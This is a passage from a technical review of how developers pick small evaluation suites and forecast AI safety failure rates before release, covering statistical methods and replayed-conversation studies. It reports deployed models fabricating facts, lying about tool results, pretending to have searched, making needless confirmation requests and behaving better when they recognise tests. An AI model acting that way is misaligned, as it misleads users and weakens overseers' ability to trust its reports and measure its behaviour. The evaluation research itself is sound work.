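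For stronger models, the regression had about three times the error of a plain average, and quadrupling the number of answers hardly helped. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the source models' true accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each score on 50 random questions has an independent chance error of about 7.1 points. Most of the differences between scores are then due to chance, so the best straight-line prediction stays close to the average:

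50% + ⅓ × (score − 50%)

For a model from the same group, this lowers the typical error from 7.1 to 4.1 points. For a new model with a true accuracy of 80%, however, the prediction averages 60%. With 200 questions the multiplier rises to ⅔, but the prediction is still 10 points too low. Likewise, if a new model failed far more often than its predecessors, the regression would predict a failure rate much closer to theirs, and such models are the most important ones to catch in a safety test.

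Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the source models by counting how often both got the same question right or both got it wrong, then correcting for chance. Two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of questions by chance, so if they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. The error tended to be larger for less similar models with every method except the plain average of a random subset, which doesn't use results from other models.

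Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random subset with twice as many questions, but the averages they report support this for stronger models but not for similar ones. For stronger models, a plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the best method with 50. For similar models, regression on 50 answers had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100.

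Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved the prediction step further. They used kernel ridge regression, which can give a model extra credit for answering particular pairs of questions correctly. They also chose the questions by minimum redundancy maximum relevance, a rule that adds questions one at a time, favouring those whose results carry much information about a model's overall score and little about the results on questions already chosen.

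On seven benchmarks, with 30 source models and a tenth of the questions, this combination had a root-mean-square error of 1.9 points for models similar to the source models, compared with 3.5 for a random subset. When Bowyer and colleagues took the source models from the weaker half and tested the strongest 30%, the combination's error rose to 11.4 points, while the random subset's was 3.8. Only AIPW had a lower error than the random subset, at 3.6, and the difference was within the experiment's uncertainty.

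A gap in strength between the source models and the tested model seems to matter more than an unfamiliar developer. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, and then tested that family, their method's error stayed at 1.9 points. But the source models in that experiment covered a wide range of scores, and a developer testing its best model yet doesn't have source models with such a range.

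Their selection rule is also poorly suited to rare failures. If every earlier model passed a prompt, its results don't show which models are better, so the rule has no basis for selecting it. A new kind of failure would probably occur on prompts like these.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

AIPW is short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, which goes back to work by Robins and Rotnitzky in 1995 on missing data. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a closely related method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. In both, a cheap predictor covers the whole pool and a random sample corrects its bias. To estimate a failure rate, a developer would take these steps:

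1. Draw a random subset of the pool, test the new model on it, and record each outcome y as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
2. Obtain a cheap prediction m of the outcome for every prompt in the pool.
3. Average the predictions over the pool.
4. Average the differences y − m over the subset, and add the result to the average from step 3.

With P for an average over the pool and S for an average over the subset, the estimate is

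P(m) + S(y − m)

Suppose the predicted failure rate averages 1.2% over the pool and 1.3% on the subset, but the model fails on only 0.5% of the subset's prompts. The predictor is therefore about 0.8 points too high, and subtracting that from the pool average gives a corrected estimate of 0.4%. A consistent error in the predictor affects both averages in the same way, so it cancels out over repeated draws.

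Zhang and colleagues predicted a new model's result on each question from the source models' results on that question. They fitted the predictor to the new model's own 50 answers, so it could adapt to a model unlike the earlier ones. For stronger models, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

If a developer fits and corrects the predictor on the same answers, and the fitted formula includes a free constant, the predictor's average error on those answers is exactly zero, so step 4 adds nothing. The estimate then has a small bias, which disappears as the subset grows. The developer can avoid this bias by fitting the predictor to other data, or by splitting the subset in two, correcting each half with a predictor fitted to the other, and averaging the results.

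"Inverse propensity" refers to a more general version in which prompts have unequal chances of selection and step 4 divides each difference by its prompt's chance, as in the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. Ling and colleagues' survey describes another variant, in which a cheap automated judge grades the model's responses to the full pool and people check a small subset. This saves human review, but the developer still has to run the new model on every prompt.

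The gain depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes. With a well-scaled predictor, the variance of the estimate is about 1 − ρ² times that from a random subset. A high correlation is hard to get when failures are rare. In the invented pool from the first section, a predictor that assigned every item its group's exact failure rate would have a ρ² of only 0.09, which gives the same small gain as proportional stratified sampling.

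To do better, the predictor has to identify individual failures. If it only flags some prompts as likely failures, ρ² is roughly the share of failures it flags times the share of its flags that are correct. If it flags half of the failures and half of its flags are correct, ρ² is about 0.25, which lowers the standard error by 13%. Halving the standard error would require both shares to be about 87%.

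In the experiments, AIPW's advantage over the plain average also shrank as the subset grew. With 50 answers, its error was 30% lower for similar models and 13% lower for stronger ones, but with 200 answers it was only 12% and 2% lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of some benchmarks, where 200 questions are a large share of the total. A developer with a pool of millions wouldn't have this problem.

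### Balanced coverage and stratified sampling

Other methods use only the text of the prompts, so they don't depend on earlier models. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) connect two prompts whenever their embeddings are closer than some threshold. They then look for the largest set of prompts with no two connected, which limits near-duplicates from any part of the embedding space.

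They tested 66 models on four benchmarks. For their recommended settings, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size, plus 1,000 stratified ones where the benchmark had categories. The table shows how well each kind of subset reproduced the model ranking (1 is perfect agreement) and the average error in accuracy for the graph-based and random subsets.

| Benchmark | Prompts chosen | Ranking: graph | Ranking: random | Ranking: proportional strata | Ranking: equal strata | Error: graph | Error: random |
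|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 116 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 200 | 0.976 | 0.976 | – | – | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 284 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 332 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The graph-based subsets ranked the models about as well as random ones, but their accuracy estimates had 1.6 to 3 times the error. They were more evenly balanced across categories than at least 92% of the random subsets, which is probably one reason for the larger error. On MMLU-Pro, the method cut mathematics from 12.5% of the questions to 6.4% and raised biology from 5.9% to 11.7%. Without weights to restore the original shares, the average is for a different mix of questions.

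Kjorvezir and colleagues also checked whether neighbouring prompts give similar results. They paired each discarded prompt with the nearest one they had kept, and counted how often a model succeeded on both or failed on both. On the three benchmarks with categories, this happened for 58.2%, 64.2% and 62.5% of pairs, compared with 57.7%, 64.0% and 62.5% of control pairs with matching category and difficulty. Once category and difficulty were known, closeness in the embedding barely helped predict results. Many of these neighbours were only moderately close, so the finding doesn't rule out that closer prompts give more similar results. But a suite of a thousand prompts from a pool of millions also has to rely on fairly distant neighbours.

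Proportional stratified sampling reproduced the rankings no better than random sampling. In a separate comparison of very small subsets, its average error was slightly larger than random sampling's (10.2 points compared with 9.2). A likely reason is that the smallest subsets had only about 11 prompts, too few to represent MMLU-Pro's 14 categories proportionally. The comparison didn't include Neyman's allocation, which suits rare failures better.

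*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of image classifiers, compared plain averages of random subsets with proportional allocation, Neyman's allocation and a difference estimator, which corrects predictions in the same way as AIPW. The better methods were up to ten times as precise as plain averages on CIFAR-10, but the improvement was modest on photographs of cars and smaller still on some other data. Proportional allocation was consistently reliable and often the best.

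These gains depended on predicting the classifier's errors accurately. With proportional allocation, a tenfold gain in precision requires strata that account for 90% of the variance in outcomes. This is possible if a classifier's confidence nearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The groups in the invented pool account for 9%, and the subject categories of a benchmark may not account for much more.

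### Choosing among random draws

A developer can also keep random sampling but avoid its worst draws. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, studied what happens when someone tests many models on one random subset. If the subset happens to contain too many easy questions, most of the models will look better than they are. With M models and a subset of k questions from a benchmark of N, the standard deviation of this shared error is

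s = σ · √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's result on a single question, and ρ is now the average correlation between the results of two models. With 100 questions drawn from a very large benchmark, 20 models, σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.3, the shared error has a standard deviation of 2.6 points and exceeds 5 points in about 5.5% of draws. If the models' results were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be 1.0 point, and the shared error would exceed 5 points less than once in a million draws.

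Testing more models doesn't remove the shared error, because the first term under the last square root stays at ρ. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlapping training data, similar designs and training one model on another's outputs. Because of this correlation, most random subsets have small average errors, but a few have much larger ones.

This long tail should not much worry a developer with one model. The standard error for a single model in the example is 4.5 points whatever the correlation, and the usual margin of error already allows for bad draws. Because of the correlation, a bad draw distorts every model's score at once, but the shared error cancels when a developer compares two models on the same subset.

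Their method, BestRand, works as follows for a subset of k questions:

1. Draw 4k questions at random and run five earlier models, called probes, on all of them.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the 4k questions.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of k questions from these, and calculate the probes' average scores on each.
4. Keep the subset whose five averages are closest to those from step 2, measured by the sum of squared differences.

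Gini and Galvani likewise chose districts whose averages matched Italy's. BestRand applies a similar criterion, but only to choose among randomly drawn subsets. If a linear function of the probes' scores explains a share R² of the variation in difficulty between questions, perfect matching would reduce the variance of the shared error by that share, and the remaining error would still be random.

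Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, 44 of them text benchmarks. Every method except the plain random subset used results from five earlier models. ZipBench, a competing method, adds artificial models to a small set of past results before clustering the questions. The table gives average errors on the text benchmarks in percentage points.

| Method | 2% of questions | 10% | 20% | 50% |
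|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 7.37 | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 6.41 | 4.72 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

BestRand's error was 15 to 19% lower than a random subset's at every size. It was still more accurate when the probes were weaker than the models under test, with an error of 1.74 points compared with 2.02 for random subsets and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks. Five earlier models are very few for tinyBenchmarks. With hundreds or thousands of earlier models, the best competitors roughly matched BestRand.

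BestRand hardly improved the ranking of models. On the text benchmarks, its average rank correlation was 0.922, compared with 0.921 for random subsets. This fits the theory, since an error that all models share doesn't change their order.

BestRand improves accuracy, but the improvement may not be worth its cost. A BestRand subset with 10% of the questions is as accurate as a random subset with about 13.5%. To choose it, five probes must each answer 40% of the benchmark, which amounts to two complete runs. If every answer costs the same, BestRand saves money only when the developer tests more than 50 models on the subset or already has the probes' results. To choose a suite of 1,000 prompts from 10,000 logged ones, the probes would produce 20,000 responses to grade.

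Rare failures would also reduce the gain. Suppose models fail in the invented pool at each group's rate, independently of each other within the group. The results of five probes would then explain only about 3% of the variance in a new model's failures, and even a perfect match would lower the standard error by only 1.5%. Stratifying by the three groups would remove three times as much variance and require no probes.

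Ling and colleagues also tested facility location, the graph-based method and two other methods that use only the prompts' text. When these methods chose a fifth of the questions from each of six benchmarks, their errors were often much larger than those of random subsets. Facility location did poorly within single benchmarks, which supports the suspicion that much of its advantage in the study by Yao and colleagues came from spreading the subset over many benchmarks.

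### Margins of error and safety prompts

A 95% confidence interval is honest if it contains the pool's true failure rate in at least 95% of draws, whatever the new model is like. A random subset can provide such an interval, for example through Hoeffding's inequality. A stratified sample can too, if the developer draws at random within every stratum and weights the results. AIPW provides an approximate interval for large subsets, based on the spread of the differences y − m, if the developer fits the predictor to other answers. This interval will be too narrow if failures are so rare that the subset contains none.

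BestRand draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one the probes favour, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies in its simple form. The developer can still get a valid margin by using one that holds for all 128 subsets at once. For 1,000 prompts, this widens the 95% margin from 4.3 to 6.5 percentage points. In practice, the usual margin for a random subset should be roughly right or somewhat too wide, because matching the probes tends to reduce the error.

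Plain regression, tinyBenchmarks, Anchor Points, facility location and the graph-based method give no such interval for a new model. Their errors on earlier models measure their past accuracy, but the experiments with stronger models show that this accuracy can disappear quickly. A larger subset would not necessarily help, because much of the error is bias.

There is very little evidence on safety prompts. Bowyer and colleagues used general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, document summaries and programming problems. Kjorvezir and colleagues used the four benchmarks in the table above. They warn that aggressive selection may omit rare but important cases, which is especially serious in safety tests.

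None of these studies measured how accurately a chosen subset estimates a rate of harmful responses below 1%. Ling and colleagues came closest, since their 44 text benchmarks included CyberSecEval 2, which tests cybersecurity risks, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On a tenth of TruthfulQA, BestRand and random subsets ranked the models almost equally well, with correlations of 0.961 and 0.959. Ling and colleagues give no separate results for CyberSecEval 2, which had only five test models.

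## Replaying logged conversations before a release, 2025 and 2026

All of these comparisons measured how well a subset reproduced results on the full set it came from. They did not measure the gap between pool and deployment, written as P(g) − D(g) in the first section. To measure that gap directly, a developer has to forecast a model's failure rates from old prompts, release the model, and count its failures in use.

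Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed logged ChatGPT conversations. They used conversations with four successive reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and forecast the failure rates of the last three. OpenAI has begun to use the method in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

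### The five steps

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
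5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method samples messages, so it estimates the failure rate per response. It simulates only one response, and the older model wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

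They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other models. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behaviour by the model, such as inventing a tool's results.

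GPT-5 graded all the responses, simulated and real. If it consistently misses half of the failures in a category, the forecast and the outcome will both be half as high as they should be, so their agreement does not measure the grader's error.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, although the model was already in use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

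The table shows failures per 100,000 responses for ten of the 20 categories. "Difficult prompts" is an existing OpenAI test made of logged prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues turned its results into forecasts by fitting a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to the test results and actual rates of the three previous models.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, from difficult prompts | GPT-5.4, actual |
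|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | – | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
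| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Across all three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a forecast that got the common and rare categories only roughly right would correlate strongly, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others.

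Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is a harder test. The difficult prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In the 13 comparisons where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts seven times (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, simulation was correct eight times and the difficult prompts nine times.

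The 92% figure applies to categories that turned out to have changed, which a developer can't identify before a release because only the forecast is available. In the published figures, simulation predicted that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. Ten of those 12 rates moved in the predicted direction, and seven moved by at least that much. The forecasts are still useful evidence for a release decision, but some may be false alarms.

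Simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that each failure would be as common as with the last model. Williams and colleagues had chosen the scoring rule in advance. If K of N real responses are failures and the forecast rate is p, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The penalty is lowest when p equals K/N. Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Under this rule, a forecast that is wrong by a given factor adds about ten times as much to the penalty in a category ten times as common, so a few common failures largely decided the result. Simulation would have had the lower average if fabricated facts were excluded, but a much worse relative result if the excluded category were lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise.

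Simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Simulation had the smaller error in only three of the other nine categories. A developer could reasonably keep the old rate as the default forecast and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

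Simulation also had a lower average penalty than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected a mistake in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### Errors from the replay environment

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, because if the forecast came from 200,000 replayed messages, it corresponds to three or four cases, and the actual rate would have produced about 70.

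The split of the error in the first section assumed that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. A replayed conversation may break that assumption, for example because a search returns different pages. Let h be the failure function in the replay environment. The forecast is then P(h), the outcome is D(g), and the error has two parts:

P(h) − D(g) = [P(h) − D(h)] + [D(h) − D(g)]

The first part comes from changed prompts and the second from the environment. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which gives an estimate of D(h). They compared rates as ratios, so the two errors multiply rather than add in their analysis.

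The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. If changed prompts doubled a forecast and the environment halved it, the two errors would cancel. The forecast would then be right by luck and might be badly wrong for the next model.

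Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product. They have since corrected this. Tool use is a more lasting problem. An agent working on a program may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and send network requests. The original state of those files and services may be impossible to rebuild, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

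A second language model can instead simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, which gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, was a more direct check because a judge can overlook differences that affect failure rates.

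### Drift of the deployment distribution

The analysis also gives a rough measure of how quickly logged prompts go out of date. The midpoints of the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 samples are about ten weeks apart, and replacing the older conversations with the newer ones changed the simulated failure rate by a factor of up to about 2.5. Some of that change may come from the different models that wrote the earlier replies, rather than from users.

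Rates also varied from week to week while a single model was deployed. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, and it was smaller only in the categories that varied most. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during these periods, so changes in what people asked account for only part of the variation.

Chance probably accounts for some of it too. If the GPT-5.1 sample were split evenly over four weeks, each week would have about 50,000 conversations. A failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would then appear about five times a week, and the worst week would often have at least twice as many cases as the best, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

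These results suggest that a suite can lose accuracy within weeks, at least for individual categories of failure. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from long periods and later concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better. Drift also makes it risky to compare a new model's rate this month with an old model's rate from last autumn. Running both models on the same prompts prevents drift from creating a difference between them, although the prompts may still be out of date.

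All of this evidence comes from one company, one product and closely related models. A new feature can change the prompts much more abruptly, and older logs contain no requests that rely on it.

### Privacy filtering

Logged conversations are private, which limits what a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees and traffic from other companies' software. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. Software then removed account identifiers and identifying details from the text.

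The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining traffic. People who choose a temporary chat may well ask about more sensitive matters than those who don't. Suppose the excluded conversations make up 20% of traffic and fail 0.30% of the time in some category, while the rest fail 0.10% of the time. The overall rate is 0.14%, but a perfect simulation would predict 0.10%. The check after release would also give 0.10%, because it excludes the same conversations.

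### Recognition of tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Training can make this awareness more common. In one training run described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, its rate rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one.

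Williams and colleagues measured in several ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. In the most direct, a separate copy of the model read a whole conversation and judged whether it was a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In its written reasoning, the model stated that it was undergoing an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8% of responses to such tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. On every measure, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

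The copy's reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. A logged conversation has such features only if a real user supplied them. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the candidate model continues conversations in which another model wrote the previous replies. It might notice the change of style, but the results don't show whether it would. Choosing a small suite from the logs shouldn't make the model more likely to recognise that it is being tested, as long as it sees one conversation at a time and the selection doesn't favour prompts that look like tests.

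### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response.

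The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs. They correctly identified which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old and came from a different group of users.

Individual forecasts can be much less accurate than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. For six categories connected with agents and tool use, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little agent or tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3%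 consist of a single greeting.

Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in deployment, even though the models in the original conversations didn't do this. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new model's quirks if they contain whatever triggers them, which for calculator hacking may be just some arithmetic.

Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

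Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They caution that both rankings may mainly reflect common faults, such as excessive compliance, and reveal little about rare and serious ones.

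### Safety benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Many public safety tests aren't designed to resemble ordinary use. Kaur's July 2026 comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real chatbot queries, described in the first section, can be used to calculate a lower bound on the MMD from the formula MMD² = A − 2B + C. With sentence embeddings, the average similarity was about 0.19 within the benchmarks (C) and 0.055 between the benchmarks and the queries (B). Since the average similarity within the queries (A) can't be negative, the MMD is at least √(0.19 − 0.11), or about 0.28. A random subset of 520 real queries, the size of AdvBench, would typically have an MMD of about 0.04.

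Kaur also calculated two other distance measures, one of them an MMD with its own scale. The benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so pooling the benchmarks would not bring them close to ordinary traffic. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

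A developer could instead keep the benchmark and weight each category's results by its share of real traffic, as Yu and colleagues did with WildChat in January 2026. This works only if the benchmark's requests are a random sample of what users ask within each category.

The size of the results suggests that they are not. For sexual content and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the formula gives 2.97% of all queries. In actual use, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 0.11% of responses. Newer training and safeguards probably explain some of this 27-fold difference. But the WildChat share presumably includes many messages that a model may answer, whereas the benchmark consists of requests it should refuse. Replaying the WildChat messages avoids this mismatch because the model responds to what people wrote.

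Yu and colleagues present their figures as rough illustrations. In another example, they estimate that copyright violations cost a medium-sized service about $10,000 a year. The estimate depends on the share of queries that try to trick the model into violating copyright. No reliable figure exists for that share, so they use the share of all queries that match known tricks, about 1%, and acknowledge that this probably overstates the risk.

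### What a smaller sample could save

Deployment simulation draws messages uniformly at random instead of using any of the selection methods in the earlier sections. It can use hundreds of thousands of messages because a model grades the responses. A smaller sample would be useful if people had to grade the responses, or if every replay required a resource-intensive simulation of tools.

For common failures, the developer could have learned nearly as much by replaying a random tenth of the conversations. The forecast for fabricated facts was 127 per 100,000, or about 25 cases in 20,000 replays, which would give a standard error of about 20%. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, for reasons that a larger sample would not have corrected.

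A suite of 1,000 conversations would contain about 14 failures if no response counted in two categories, since the actual rates for GPT-5.4 in all 20 categories add up to about 1.4% of responses. This is enough to estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. But self-harm failures occurred only 3.7 times per 100,000 responses, so the expected number in the suite would be 0.04. With equal weights, a single one would raise the estimated rate to 100 per 100,000. Kernel thinning could match the pool's mix of conversations more closely, but each response would still count for a thousandth of the total.

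For a particular rare failure, the developer would do better to sample cases likely to show it more heavily and weight the results, as in Neyman's allocation. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to find the most valuable conversations for safety tests.

Suppose a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, and a classifier flags 1% of messages, which account for 90% of the failures. With the best split between flagged and unflagged messages, about 33,500 replays would match the precision of 200,000 random ones. That is five sixths fewer replays, but the suite would still need tens of thousands of messages. About 7,700 would be flagged. The other 25,700 or so would usually contain no failures, so the developer would learn little about cases the classifier misses.

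## Rare failures and adversarial prompts

However a developer chooses a suite, it leaves out nearly all of the pool, and a model could fail on everything it leaves out. Take any suite of n different prompts from a pool of N, with any weights, and define a failure function by

f(x) = 0 if x is in the suite, and f(x) = 1 otherwise

Suppose a failure function is 0 on every prompt in the suite and 1 on every other prompt in the pool. The measured failure rate is zero, but the pool's rate is 1 − n/N, which is 99.9% for a suite of 1,000 prompts from a pool of a million. Such a function exists for any herded, thinned, stratified or random suite, and the pool's rate is high whenever the suite is small relative to the pool. A guarantee for a fixed suite therefore needs an assumption that excludes this function. The kernel bound assumes a limit on the function's norm. If even one omitted prompt has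 a similarity of 0.99 to a prompt in the suite, the norm is at least 7.1, so any limit below 7.1 excludes the function.

Random drawing avoids the counterexample only if the failure function doesn't depend on the suite. For any one such function, most draws give a failure rate close to the pool's. But no draw does this for every failure function, since someone who has seen the suite can always construct the function above. The developer must therefore either finish the model before drawing the suite or keep the suite from influencing the model's training data and its engineers' decisions.

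### Reuse, leaks and redrawing

Developers often reuse suites, which breaks this condition. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a limit on the damage. If everything the developer has learned from the suite fits into k bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next models, so the probability of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin becomes

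√((ln 40 + k ln 2) / (2n))

With 1,000 prompts, revealing ten pass-or-fail verdicts on earlier models widens the margin of error from 4.3 to 7.3 percentage points. Revealing a list of the five prompts that failed, which takes about 43 bits to encode, widens it from 4.3 to 12.9 points.

Reuse often does less harm than this worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, where competitors repeatedly checked their models against one test set and the final ranking used another set only once. But competitors saw only their scores on the first set, and a developer who reads the failed prompts and trains on them learns far more about the test set.

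Training on the suite can produce a mild form of the counterexample. If a developer trains the model to pass the suite's 1,000 prompts and its behavior on other prompts doesn't change, the measured failure rate falls to zero while the pool's rate stays very close to 0.47%. This can happen by accident when a public test's prompts end up in training data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, for leaked benchmark items. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after its answer. A test item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and reference answer without having seen them in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%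 of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a model could have solved some leaked items anyway, but the strict matching rule also misses items that a model remembers only roughly.

A well-known prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* describes tests of a published insider trading scenario and 200 rewritten versions of different lengths. One Llama 3 model broke the rules in over 85% of runs with the published wording, but in 1% with shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke them in any version. The cause is unknown, but length may explain part of the difference, since Llama 2 also failed more often on longer versions.

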